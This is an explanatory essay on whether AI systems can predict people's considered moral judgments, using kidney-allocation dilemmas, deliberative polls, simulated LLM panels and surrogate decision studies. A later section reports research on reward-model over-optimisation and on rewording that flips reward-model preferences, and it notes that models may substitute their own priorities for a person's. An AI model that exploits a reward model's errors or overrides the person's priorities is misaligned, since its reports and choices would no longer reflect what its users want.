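It is less clear whether the order of cases affects philosophers' principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that it changed how many philosophers then endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later experiment, 59% endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other, too close to show any effect. Years of reflection may therefore stabilise a person's general principles more than her verdicts on cases. If so, an AI might predict Ana's eventual view on equal claims to treatment more reliably than her eventual view on A and B.

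### What a weekend can show about a year

These studies show that views can move by tens of percentage points in a few days, and that people who receive the same materials move differently. They don't show where people would end up if they kept deliberating. The ten months after Dallas were ordinary life during an election campaign, whereas Ana's imagined year consists of reading and argument about one question. Most of the philosophers spent a minute or two on each case rather than a year on one.

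Early changes in a person's view may not point towards their final view. In her first week, Ana might meet parents who are waiting for a kidney and become surer that children should count, and she might not find the argument for equal claims until the eighth month. Someone who measured her views after a weekend would then predict the opposite of what she came to believe.

### Quick and slow answers from the same people

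*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the first direct attempt to predict slow judgments from quick ones. The main motive was that slow judgments take a long time to collect. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, estimates on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that one slow judgment could take five hours, enough time to collect 600 judgments of 30 seconds each. If quick judgments carry some information about slow ones, it may be better to collect many quick ones and a few slow ones than to spend all the available time on slow ones.

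Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people estimated quantities without looking anything up, for example by giving the probability that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. In the second, they judged whether statements by politicians and journalists were true. They could search online and had longer periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

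The algorithms had to predict the last answer. They were scored on the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, so predicting 0.6 for someone who answered 0.9 counts as a squared error of 0.09. The researchers also simulated a dataset that would be less expensive to collect by hiding most of the slower answers during training, so that only 3% of person-question pairs had a slow answer.

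| Method | Estimates, all slow answers | Estimates, 3% of them | Political claims, all slow answers | Political claims, 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Copy the most similar people | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Hidden traits of people and questions | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
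| Everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Typical answer to a true or false statement | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

An average squared error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. With 3% of the slow answers, the best method kept about two-thirds of its improvement over that baseline on estimates and slightly more on political claims. This suggests that quick answers can partly replace slow ones.

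It is much weaker evidence about predicting an individual. The method that did best with all the slow answers ignored who was answering and used only what people in general had said about the question. For 80% of the test cases, the researchers also hid the person's own quick answer, so the scores barely test whether Ana's first reaction predicts her later view. Plots of the raw data are more informative. They show that people who were confident after 15 seconds usually gave similar answers later, while those who began near 50% often became confident in one direction or the other.

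Evans and colleagues write that their dataset has serious limitations and is unlikely to be a good testing ground. They give three main reasons:

- The slow answers were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so there was little change to predict.
- Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, which made real differences between people hard to separate from noise. The best two-thirds may not have differed in skill at all.
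- Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. They therefore couldn't predict answers to questions that nobody had answered yet.

A current language model would probably do much better on new questions, because it has already learned a lot about what people find hard. It couldn't fix the other two problems, which are in the data.

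The bottom row of the table shows another reason for caution. That method was given whether each statement was true, and it predicted the average answer for true statements or for false ones accordingly. On political claims it beat every algorithm. People who research a factual claim tend to move towards the truth, so a model given the truth can roughly predict their considered answers. Ana's choice between A and B has no agreed answer to give a model. Evans and colleagues point out that slow judgments needn't be about facts, and they began a third task in which researchers rated how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part for the results to be usable.

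### From minutes to a year

Evans and colleagues included some slow answers in their algorithms' training data. A model predicting Ana's view after a year would have no examples of views formed over that long. It would have to learn how people's views change over ten minutes, an hour or a day, and extend the pattern to a year.

Suppose her position is scored from 0 (certain that B should get the kidney) to 10 (certain that she should draw lots). She is at 2.0 after one minute's thought and 3.0 after ten. Two simple patterns fit both answers. She may move another point each time her thinking time grows tenfold, or each tenfold increase may move her half as far as the one before.

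| Time spent | Steady movement | Slowing movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 minutes | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 7.7 | 4.0 |

Under one pattern, she favours lots after a year, and under the other she still leans towards B. Asking her again after 100 minutes would distinguish these two, but many other curves would fit all three answers. No smooth curve would allow for an argument that changes her mind in the eighth month. Evans and colleagues say that quick guesses about many practical questions improve gradually with time, but that in a long calculation a person may have no idea of the answer until the end. Nobody knows whether moral reflection is more like answering those practical questions or doing a long calculation.

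Another approach is to advance in small steps. Ought connects the project to a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Distillation means training a fast AI system to predict a person's judgments. Amplification means giving the person help, such as copies of that system, so she can make better judgments than she could alone. A new system then learns to predict the better judgments, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle needs to improve the judgments only slightly, but mistakes can accumulate. Going from one hour of thought to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings. If each doubling independently distorted 5% of Ana's views, only 57% would remain undistorted at the end.

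### Predicting what a committee would decide

In some proposals, an AI would predict what a committee, rather than an individual, would conclude after studying a question, and then act on that prediction. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) review related work in which language models predict how each member of a group would rate a proposed joint statement. They also mention a proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems.

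A committee can be easier to predict than its members. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of ending up in favour of lots, predicting that any one of them will favour lots will be wrong 40% of the time, but the majority will favour lots 98% of the time. Combining votes also magnifies small biases in the model's estimates. If each member's real chance is 55% and the model puts it at 45%, the model gives lots a 16% chance of winning when the true figure is 84%. Real members also influence one another, so their votes aren't independent and the verdict is less certain than these figures suggest. Even a correct prediction of the committee's verdict would be wrong about Ana if she were in the minority.

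Revel and Pénigaud object to giving such predictions binding force, and their objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate prediction. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. A deliberative poll already describes a hypothetical public that had time to learn and discuss, and that chose only among options the organisers set. A prediction of such a poll is even further from anything people have decided. They compare such predictions to *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews one voter and then picks the government. Revel and Pénigaud would instead use the predictions to help people examine their own views.

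### Simulated deliberation against a real panel

So far, the predictions don't seem accurate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six language models against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The models included GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, all with reasoning switched off.

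For each model, the researchers built 498 simulated participants from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. Each simulated participant, or agent, had a real person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The researchers compared the share who wanted to resume construction, leaving out the undecided, with the real panel's share at the corresponding stages:

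| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After the debate | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping. The information moved the real panel slightly towards resuming and moved five of the six models towards stopping. All six models could state the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so ignorance of the result doesn't explain the difference. Knowing the result doesn't explain it either, because no model came more than two points closer to the panel when the researchers gave the plant a fictional name.

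Debate also explained little of the agents' changes of mind. When Jang and colleagues had the same agents speak for three rounds without seeing what anyone else said, the final shares differed from those after a debate by at most nine points. In another test, every agent read an argument against its current position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. Fewer switched when the label named another participant than when there was no label. In Goyal and colleagues' real groups, by contrast, people tended to move towards what others had argued for.

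In a separate experiment with invented Korean citizens and other policy questions, groups of GPT-6-sol agents ended with similar opinions on six of seven questions, whether they started unanimous on one side, unanimous on the other, or evenly split. On five of them, actual public opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final opinions. Agreement among simulated people may therefore reflect the language model's bias rather than show that reflection leads everyone to the same view. For example, if a hundred simulated versions of Ana's year all ended with her drawing lots, the model might be biased towards drawing lots.

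A small change to the prompt also affected how many agents changed sides. About half did when the prompt left out their starting position, and far fewer did when one line restated it. An engineer could therefore make a simulated Ana look open-minded or stubborn without learning anything about her. A reader could not detect this from the transcript of a debate. When two other language models rated the debates for respect, reasons and responsiveness, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on nearly every measure as groups in which many did.

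The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Each agent had only five facts about the person it represented, much less than a two-hour interview contains, and the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. Better-informed agents might start closer to the people they represent. But when the researchers told the agents which side their real counterparts had taken at the start, the final shares moved closer to the panel's mostly because the agents stayed on that side.

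Jang and colleagues could compare only group shares, because the organisers released individual answers from the first survey but not the later ones. The real panel's share barely moved during the three days of discussion, from 59.3% to 59.2%. That could mean almost nobody changed their mind, or that a fifth of the panel switched in each direction. Even a simulation that matched both figures might have been wrong about most of the people who switched. The models failed at the easier task of predicting the average, and the test couldn't show whether they could predict how any one person would change.

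### No labels for long reflection

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer attached to an example. None of these studies has labels for what people conclude after a year of reflection, and nobody could collect labels for reflection procedures that no human could complete.

Without labels for views after long reflection, we can't detect errors in predicting them. Two models might predict people's views after a weekend equally well but give opposite answers about Ana's year, and no existing data would show which was wrong. Training wouldn't correct the worse model either, because it adjusts a model only where there is an answer to compare with. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for labels. Six models agreed on the Korean panel's result, and all six were wrong. If the panel had never met, their agreement might have looked like strong evidence.

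Researchers could partly test extrapolation on shorter periods. They could train a model on judgments that took up to an hour, have it predict people's views after a day, and check the predictions. They could then repeat this from a day to a weekend and from a weekend to a month. If the errors grew slowly and steadily, that would be some reason to trust a prediction one step further. If accuracy fell sharply between a weekend and a month, nobody should rely on the model to predict views after a year. They would need to keep each person's answers at every stage, since averages would hide the individual changes that matter for predicting Ana's views.

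They could also pay several hundred people to spend a year on one question, which would be expensive but would produce real labels. Each person could take only one path through the material, so the study couldn't show what Ana would have concluded if she had read the essay on equal claims before the one on dependents. It could show how much order matters on average if the researchers assigned the order at random.

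## Edge cases and why prediction fails there

A model has no data on what Ana would think after a year of reflection, and it may also have none on an unusual case that she meets this afternoon. An edge case is a case unlike those a model learned from, or one on which the person's own principles conflict or give no clear answer. There are at least five kinds, and prediction fails on each for a different reason:

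| Kind of case | Example | Why prediction fails | Does Ana have an answer already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the data | A patient with 12 children | The model extends a pattern beyond the range where it holds | Usually |
| Near indifference | A against B | Small errors in the weights change the winner | A slight leaning, or a wish to draw lots |
| Principles in conflict | A promise to one patient against another patient's children | Her past choices don't show how she trades one principle against the other | Sometimes |
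| A concept that no longer clearly applies | Two copies of one person | Different rules fit all her past choices equally well | Probably not |
| An extreme option found by searching | The highest-scoring of 1,000 draft policies | The search favours options that the model overrates | Usually, once she reads it |

If Ana's preference is stable, a wrong prediction means the model lacks a fact about her that the right data could reveal. But if she would form her answer in response to how the question is worded, she has no answer until she is asked, and a model that learned her reply perfectly could still be wrong a week later.

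### Outside the range of her choices

Suppose none of the patients in Ana's 60 pairs had more than three children. The model from the first section adds 0.4 points for each child and subtracts 0.5 for each violent crime. It then compares a patient with 12 children and five violent crimes to one with three children and no crimes. The first scores 4.8 − 2.5 = 2.3 and the second scores 1.2, so the model gives Ana a 75% chance of choosing the first. She might find that absurd, because the twelfth child matters far less to her than the first. A model that gives every child the same weight can describe her choices well between zero and three children and still be badly wrong at 12.

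Ten of the 20 people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* used thresholds or similar rules, which a weighted sum can't express. One considered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is enormous suffering whether one child goes through it or two. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so several people counted waiting time only if it was at least five years. Two others cared about child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young.

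With that last rule, a model can be right on average and wrong in most cases. If Ana gives 0.8 points per child to patients under 50 and nothing to older ones, and the two groups are equally common, a weighted sum will give everyone about 0.4 points per child. That is too low for every younger patient with children and too high for every older one. A neural network could learn the exception, but only from pairs that contain it. If an exception applies to 2% of random pairs, a set of 60 will include about one on average, and 30% of people will see none.

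Some cases involve a feature that isn't in the data. For example, a patient who gave a kidney to a stranger years ago might now need one herself. Ana might say immediately that this woman should come first. The model has no weight for past donation, so it scores her as if she had never donated.

### Close calls and coin flips

Ana's original choice between A and B is a different kind of edge case. Everything about it is familiar, but B leads by only 0.3 points, and the lead would disappear if the true weight for each child were 0.3 instead of 0.4. Even with perfect weights, the prediction would often be wrong, because people waver most between options this close.

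Someone who is close to indifferent loses little if an assistant picks the wrong patient, but people can also refuse to choose for other reasons. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

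If people flipped coins only when they had no leaning, forcing them to choose would split their answers evenly between the patients. Adding half of the 275 coin flips to each side would give the less popular patient 23% of the votes, but that patient got only 17% in the group that had to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the less popular patient only about 29% of the time if forced to choose, so they had a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

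In one of the researchers' examples, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. An assistant that learned from the forced choices would favour the lighter drinker every time, so in 1,000 such pairs the heavier drinkers would get no kidneys, instead of the roughly 500 they would get from coin flips. Ana might consistently prefer to draw lots, but the Bradley-Terry formula cannot output that answer.

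McElfresh and colleagues added it as a third response with its own score. In the simplest version, each patient's score is the patient's lead over the other, g or −g, and the coin flip has a fixed score λ:

P(coin flip) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(g) + exp(−g))

With λ = 1 and two equal patients, the model predicts that people will choose a coin flip 58% of the time and each patient 21% of the time. If one patient leads by two points, it predicts a coin flip 27% of the time and that patient 72% of the time. Someone clicking at random would choose each response a third of the time, so the formula distinguishes random clicking from a belief that the two patients have equal claims.

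The researchers fitted several such models to 106 people who had flipped at least one coin in a longer survey. The version above fit best for 29 of them. For 22 others, the best version was one in which people flip coins when both patients seem deserving. For another 11, it was one in which people flip coins when the patients are very different, which is hard to explain. A small neural network fit best for 30. These counts are uncertain because each model was trained on only 20 answers per person and several models performed about equally well. The better versions typically assigned a probability of about 43% to people's actual responses, compared with 33% for guessing among three responses.

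### Principles without an exchange rate

Suppose a surgeon has promised the next kidney to a patient without children, and a mother of three joins the list before it arrives. Ana believes that promises matter and that patients with children should come first. Either principle alone would decide the case, but here they conflict. None of her 60 pairs involved a promise, so we can't tell from her choices how many children would justify breaking one, and she may never have thought about it.

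Feeling conflicted between two claims differs from judging them equal, and a small change to the case can help tell the two apart. If Ana thinks the claims are exactly equal, one extra year of life for the mother should tip the balance. If she still can't choose, she didn't see the claims as equal, and a model that predicts indifference is wrong about her. Coin flips alone don't distinguish conflict from equality. McElfresh and colleagues also tried a model in which people flip a coin unless one patient is better on every feature, but it wasn't the best fit for any of the 106 people. Perhaps conflict rarely causes indecision, or perhaps the model's rule is too strict a description of conflict.

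The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* show how people decide when considerations conflict. Participants all judged the same two difficult pairs of patients, splitting 14 to 6 on the first and 12 to 8 on the second. In the second pair, one patient would gain 20 years and the other, who had a dependent, would gain ten. One participant felt stuck and chose the patient who would gain more years. Another thought the advantages on each side cancelled out and chose the other patient based on waiting time. A third reasoned that ten years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult, and said they wouldn't sleep well after making the decision.

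Most of the 20 people interviewed liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but when asked for the weights, they could only say which features mattered more. Six were unsure of their judgments. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered, including one who first dismissed working hours and then used them as a sign of how well the patient would live. A model trained on their final choices would treat even a view someone formed during the interview as a settled trade-off.

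### One patient or two?

Suppose a hospital can copy a person's mind into a second body. This morning a patient became two people with the same memories, and both will die without surgery tonight. The surgeons have time to operate either on both of them or on one other patient, whose operation takes twice as long.

Ana thinks hospitals should save as many people as they can. If the copies are two people, that principle favours operating on them. If they are one person in two bodies, each choice saves one person and she would draw lots. Everyone she has judged had one body and one mind, so a rule that counts bodies and a rule that counts minds predict her past choices equally well, and more choices about ordinary patients wouldn't show which rule she follows.

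Ana probably doesn't have an answer for a better model to find. She might count the copies as one person on the first morning and as two after a year of separate lives, without knowing when the change happens. She might save both if someone called them twins, but draw lots if someone called one of them a backup. Her idea of a person worked well until now because she had never had to apply it to copies.

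Medicine has faced a milder version of this problem. Before ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped at about the same time, so nobody needed to say which of them determined whether someone was alive. Once machines could keep a heart beating in someone whose brain had stopped working, doctors and legislators had to decide. They couldn't settle the question by looking at how people had used the word "dead", because that usage fitted both a definition based on the heart and one based on the brain.

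### Two rules that usually agree

The rules about bodies and minds agree on every ordinary case. More often, a model's rule differs slightly from the person's own, and the two disagree on some ordinary cases. We can calculate how many with a few assumptions.

For a random pair of patients, let H be the gap between their scores under Ana's own rule, and M the gap under the model's rule. Assume that both gaps follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, that they are jointly normal, and that their correlation is 0.9. Then we can write:

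M = 0.9H + √(1 − 0.9²) × E

E is a standard normal error that is independent of H. Plot H and E as the coordinates of a point, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Each rule draws a line through the centre and chooses A on one side of it and B on the other. The angle between the two lines is arccos(0.9), or 25.8 degrees. The rules disagree only when the point falls into one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which take up 51.7 of the 360 degrees, or 14%. For any correlation ρ:

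P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

At 0.9, the rules make the same choice in about 86% of pairs. At 0.99 the figure is 95.5%.

The disagreements are also hard to learn from, because they occur where Ana's own scores are close. The average gap between her scores on those pairs is 0.28, compared with 0.80 on all pairs. If one standard deviation equals one point in the Bradley-Terry formula, she will follow her own rule only about 57% of the time when the two rules disagree. Her 60 pairs would include about nine disagreements, and she would follow her own rule on about five of them.

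A program could also use the remaining pairs, since the two rules predict slightly different probabilities even when they favour the same patient. But if it knew both rules in advance and only had to decide which was Ana's, 60 pairs would typically favour the right one by about 3.5 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 145 pairs. In practice, it would have to consider many more than two rules. It would need far fewer pairs if they were chosen to make the rules disagree strongly.

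### Searching for the highest score

A small difference between two rules matters more when an AI searches for the option that one of them rates highest. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 policies for allocating kidneys and recommends the one with the highest predicted score. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the recommended policy's expected predicted score is 3.24. If the correlation between predicted scores and scores under Ana's own rule is 0.9, the policy's expected score under her rule is 0.9 × 3.24, or 2.92.

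Ana's real favourite among the 1,000 drafts would score 3.24 on average, so with a policy that scores 2.92 she loses about a tenth of what a perfect search would have gained her. That policy is still better than 99.8% of the drafts by her standards. A wider search would help her further, because under these assumptions the loss is always a tenth of the possible gain.

The result can be much worse if the model occasionally makes enormous errors. Imagine a model that scores 999 drafts in 1,000 exactly as Ana would. To the remaining one it adds a huge bonus that has nothing to do with the draft's quality, perhaps because of an odd phrase. The bonuses vary so much in size that whichever draft has the largest one wins. The expected scores by Ana's own rule are:

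| Drafts searched | Perfect model | Correlation of 0.9 | Rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 0.00 |

The model in the last column would choose correctly in 99.9% of comparisons between two random drafts, so it would look far better on held-out questions than the model in the column beside it. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 drafts has a bonus. Among 10,000 drafts it is almost certain, and using the model would then be no better for Ana than picking a draft at random.

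Whether searching harder hurts her depends on where extreme scores come from. If errors have heavier tails than real merit, meaning that enormous errors are more common than equally enormous merit, the highest scores come mostly from errors and the search selects for them. If real merit has the heavier tails, the highest scores are mostly deserved. Ordinary pairs provide little evidence about either tail because hardly any of them contain an extreme option.

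### A preference score that stops working

Over-optimisation occurs when pushing a predicted score higher makes the true score fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated one reward model's scores as the true, or "gold", scores and trained other reward models on its judgments. They then optimised against those other models, either by picking the highest-scoring of many answers or by training the language model further. With both methods, the gold score eventually fell as optimisation continued.

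For further training, the gold score follows a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of preference data. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting value at d = 7.4. For any positive α and β, the peak comes at 37% of the distance at which the score returns to its starting value. An engineer who watched only the predicted score could train past the peak.

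The 2024 paper found much the same curve for methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, so leaving out the explicit score doesn't remove the problem. Both studies used a model's verdicts as the truth (GPT-4's, in the later one). They show that a learned score can diverge from the judge it imitates, but not how soon it would do so if the judge were a person. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect, so we can't tell from the curve how many more answers from Ana would make a given amount of search safe.

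*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently once the inputs change. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), several versions of a reward model had similar accuracy on familiar data but differed on reWordBench, which transforms the inputs. The best version, trained specifically to be robust, scored 72.7% on that test.

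Rewording text without changing its meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) started with pairs that the models had judged correctly and used a program to reword the text for up to 15 rounds, stopping as soon as the preference flipped. Because the program searched for failures, its success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording would cause one. But an AI that searches for high scores is also, in effect, searching for inputs that the reward model overrates.

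Some of these errors are easy to correct. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a method that uses a reward model to generate examples of its own failures and adds some of them to its training data. Adding about 5% made the model more robust to altered inputs with little loss of usefulness. The researchers don't claim that it is robust to every kind of change. The method also needs someone to know which answer is better, and nobody knows that for the two copies in the operating theatre.

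### Would a language model do better?

Someone could object that most of these failures are specific to narrow models fitted to a few dozen choices. A language model's training text includes centuries of argument about fairness, promises and punishment, and much philosophy about copied minds. Such a model can account for a past kidney donation even though nobody fitted a weight for it, and it is unlikely to give 12 children four times the weight of three.

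The kidney cases give this reply some support. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with participants in earlier studies. When one patient was better in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models reliably did too, without needing to be trained on kidney choices first.

When people disagreed about which of two patients to choose, most models often favoured the one the majority had rejected. The models were less willing than people to let having children or drinking lightly make up for serious crimes. They also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. Several treated a single feature as decisive. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking and health, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama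 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking above age when earlier questions stayed in the conversation, but reversed that order when each question came in a new conversation. Because their priorities changed with the chat history, they are a weak guide to a particular person's priorities.

The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, even when the researchers reworded that option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". When they chose a patient, they nearly always chose the same one. Across 14 pairs, people picked the less popular patient in 17% of answers, while the models departed from the majority's choice in 0.2% to 6%. This comparison is partly unfair, because it sets many people against one model that answered repeatedly. A model of Ana alone should be consistent wherever she is. The models' failure to choose the coin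 flip more often is the clearer problem, since a person who wants to draw lots has given a definite answer.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on the same people's remaining choices. The best of the four was Qwen-3-14B:

| | Choice between two patients | With a coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B before training | 58.0% | 45.2% |
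| Qwen-3-14B after training | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Small neural network | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Decision tree (a list of if-then rules) | 77.6% | 64.4% |

After training, the language model did about as well as two simple methods trained only on these choices, so its broad knowledge added little here. But the test pairs resembled the training pairs, which suits the simple methods, so the result doesn't show which would do better in cases involving 12 children or a past donation. Training also made the language models flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made.

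Language models also have their own moral biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting, and that most models leaned towards answering "no". A model that leans towards "no" might say that the hospital shouldn't move B ahead of A, and also that it shouldn't keep A ahead of B. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in everyday dilemmas the models showed both biases and the human participants showed neither. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar lean towards "no" outside moral dilemmas. When the researchers replaced neutral options in English questions with "yes" and "no", answers equivalent to "no" became 31% to 203% more common, depending on the model.

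Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also change a model's moral judgments. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral views were really effects of how researchers presented the options. A model's prediction of Ana's verdict on the copied patients could change for the same reason, even if the model had learned nothing new about her.

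These biases probably come from chatbot training rather than from the model's broad knowledge. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the one that Meta had trained to be a chatbot. They found neither bias in the version without that training, or in Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on millions of human answers from psychology experiments. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". So a chatbot may be a poor choice for predicting people's moral views, even if the model underneath it is a good one.

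Two chatbots from the same company can also disagree sharply. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested GPT-4o and o1-mini 1,000 times each on trolley versions of the switch and push cases from the experiment with philosophers. GPT-4o said yes to diverting the trolley 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o never said yes to pushing the man, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. If broad moral knowledge settled such cases, their answers should have been much closer.

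All these chatbots are now old, and newer ones may be steadier, but scale alone may not be enough. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested how models score a robot's performance when the task description is reworded without changing its meaning. The test included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and many of the general models changed their scores substantially. Two dedicated reward models were much more consistent. Judging a robot is easier than judging a moral conflict because there is usually a fact about whether the robot did the task, and developers can train models on that.

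Broad knowledge therefore helps most with rare cases where most people would share Ana's answer, such as the patient who once donated a kidney. It helps less when her principles conflict, because people resolve such conflicts differently and the model may substitute its own priorities for hers. It also doesn't prevent over-optimisation, which occurred in the 2022 experiments even though the reward models were language models. In the case of the two copies, a language model could set out the arguments for counting them as one person or as two, but it would have to guess which would persuade Ana, because she hasn't heard any of them.

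## Acting on a prediction, asking, and changing the person by asking

An assistant that can't tell what Ana would say about the two copies can ask her instead of guessing. But asking about everything would take up too much of her time, so the assistant needs a rule for when to ask.

Suppose its prediction has probability p of being right. Acting on a wrong prediction costs L and asking costs c, in the same units. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × L, so the assistant should ask when:

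(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a mistake causes a loss of L = 100 and asking a question causes a loss of c = 5. If the assistant's prediction has probability p = 0.90 of being right, acting on it has an expected loss of 10, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.97 the expected loss is 3, so it should act. The break-even point is p = 1 − c/L, or 95%. If L were only 4, asking would never be worthwhile. If L were 10,000, asking would be justified at any confidence below 99.95%.

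This version of the rule assumes that Ana's reply is always right. If she departs from her usual answer 4% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises from 5 to 9, and the break-even point drops to 91%. On a close call, where she might depart from it 20% of the time, the assistant should ask only if p is below 75%. Mistakes on close calls also usually matter less to her, which is another reason not to interrupt.

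### Confidence on unusual cases

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 predictions with 97% confidence and gets 970 right. Its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right, looks perfect. But 50 of the predictions are about edge cases, and it gets only 35 of those right, compared with 935 of the 950 about familiar cases. Acting on an edge case therefore has an expected loss of 30, and the assistant should have asked about all 50.

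Such a failure is hard to detect because edge cases are rare. To be reasonably sure that a model's accuracy on them is above 95%, a tester would need to see about 59 correct predictions in a row, since a model with exactly 95% accuracy would get that many right only about 5% of the time. If one case in 50 is an edge case, Ana would have to judge about 2,950 cases to yield 59 edge cases. Even then, correct predictions about unusually large families would be little evidence that the model is accurate about broken promises.

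A model may answer a repeated question consistently and still be wrong, so consistency is an unreliable measure of confidence. Park and colleagues' twins were much more consistent than accurate, and the language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested in 2025 rarely changed their choice of kidney patient, even when most people disagreed with it. Neither study directly measured calibration on edge cases, but both suggest that when a case looks unlike its data, an assistant should distrust high confidence and ask the person.

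### When nobody can ask the patient

Doctors often have to decide for patients in a coma or with severe dementia. If the patient left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as months in a coma after a stroke, and separately asked surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. The later *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*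 tabulates studies involving cognitive impairment, with a median agreement of 71% and individual results from 33% to 100%.

High agreement doesn't always mean that surrogates know the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. The published counts make it possible to compare the surrogates with someone who always gives the patients' most common answer:

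| Choice | Surrogates correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

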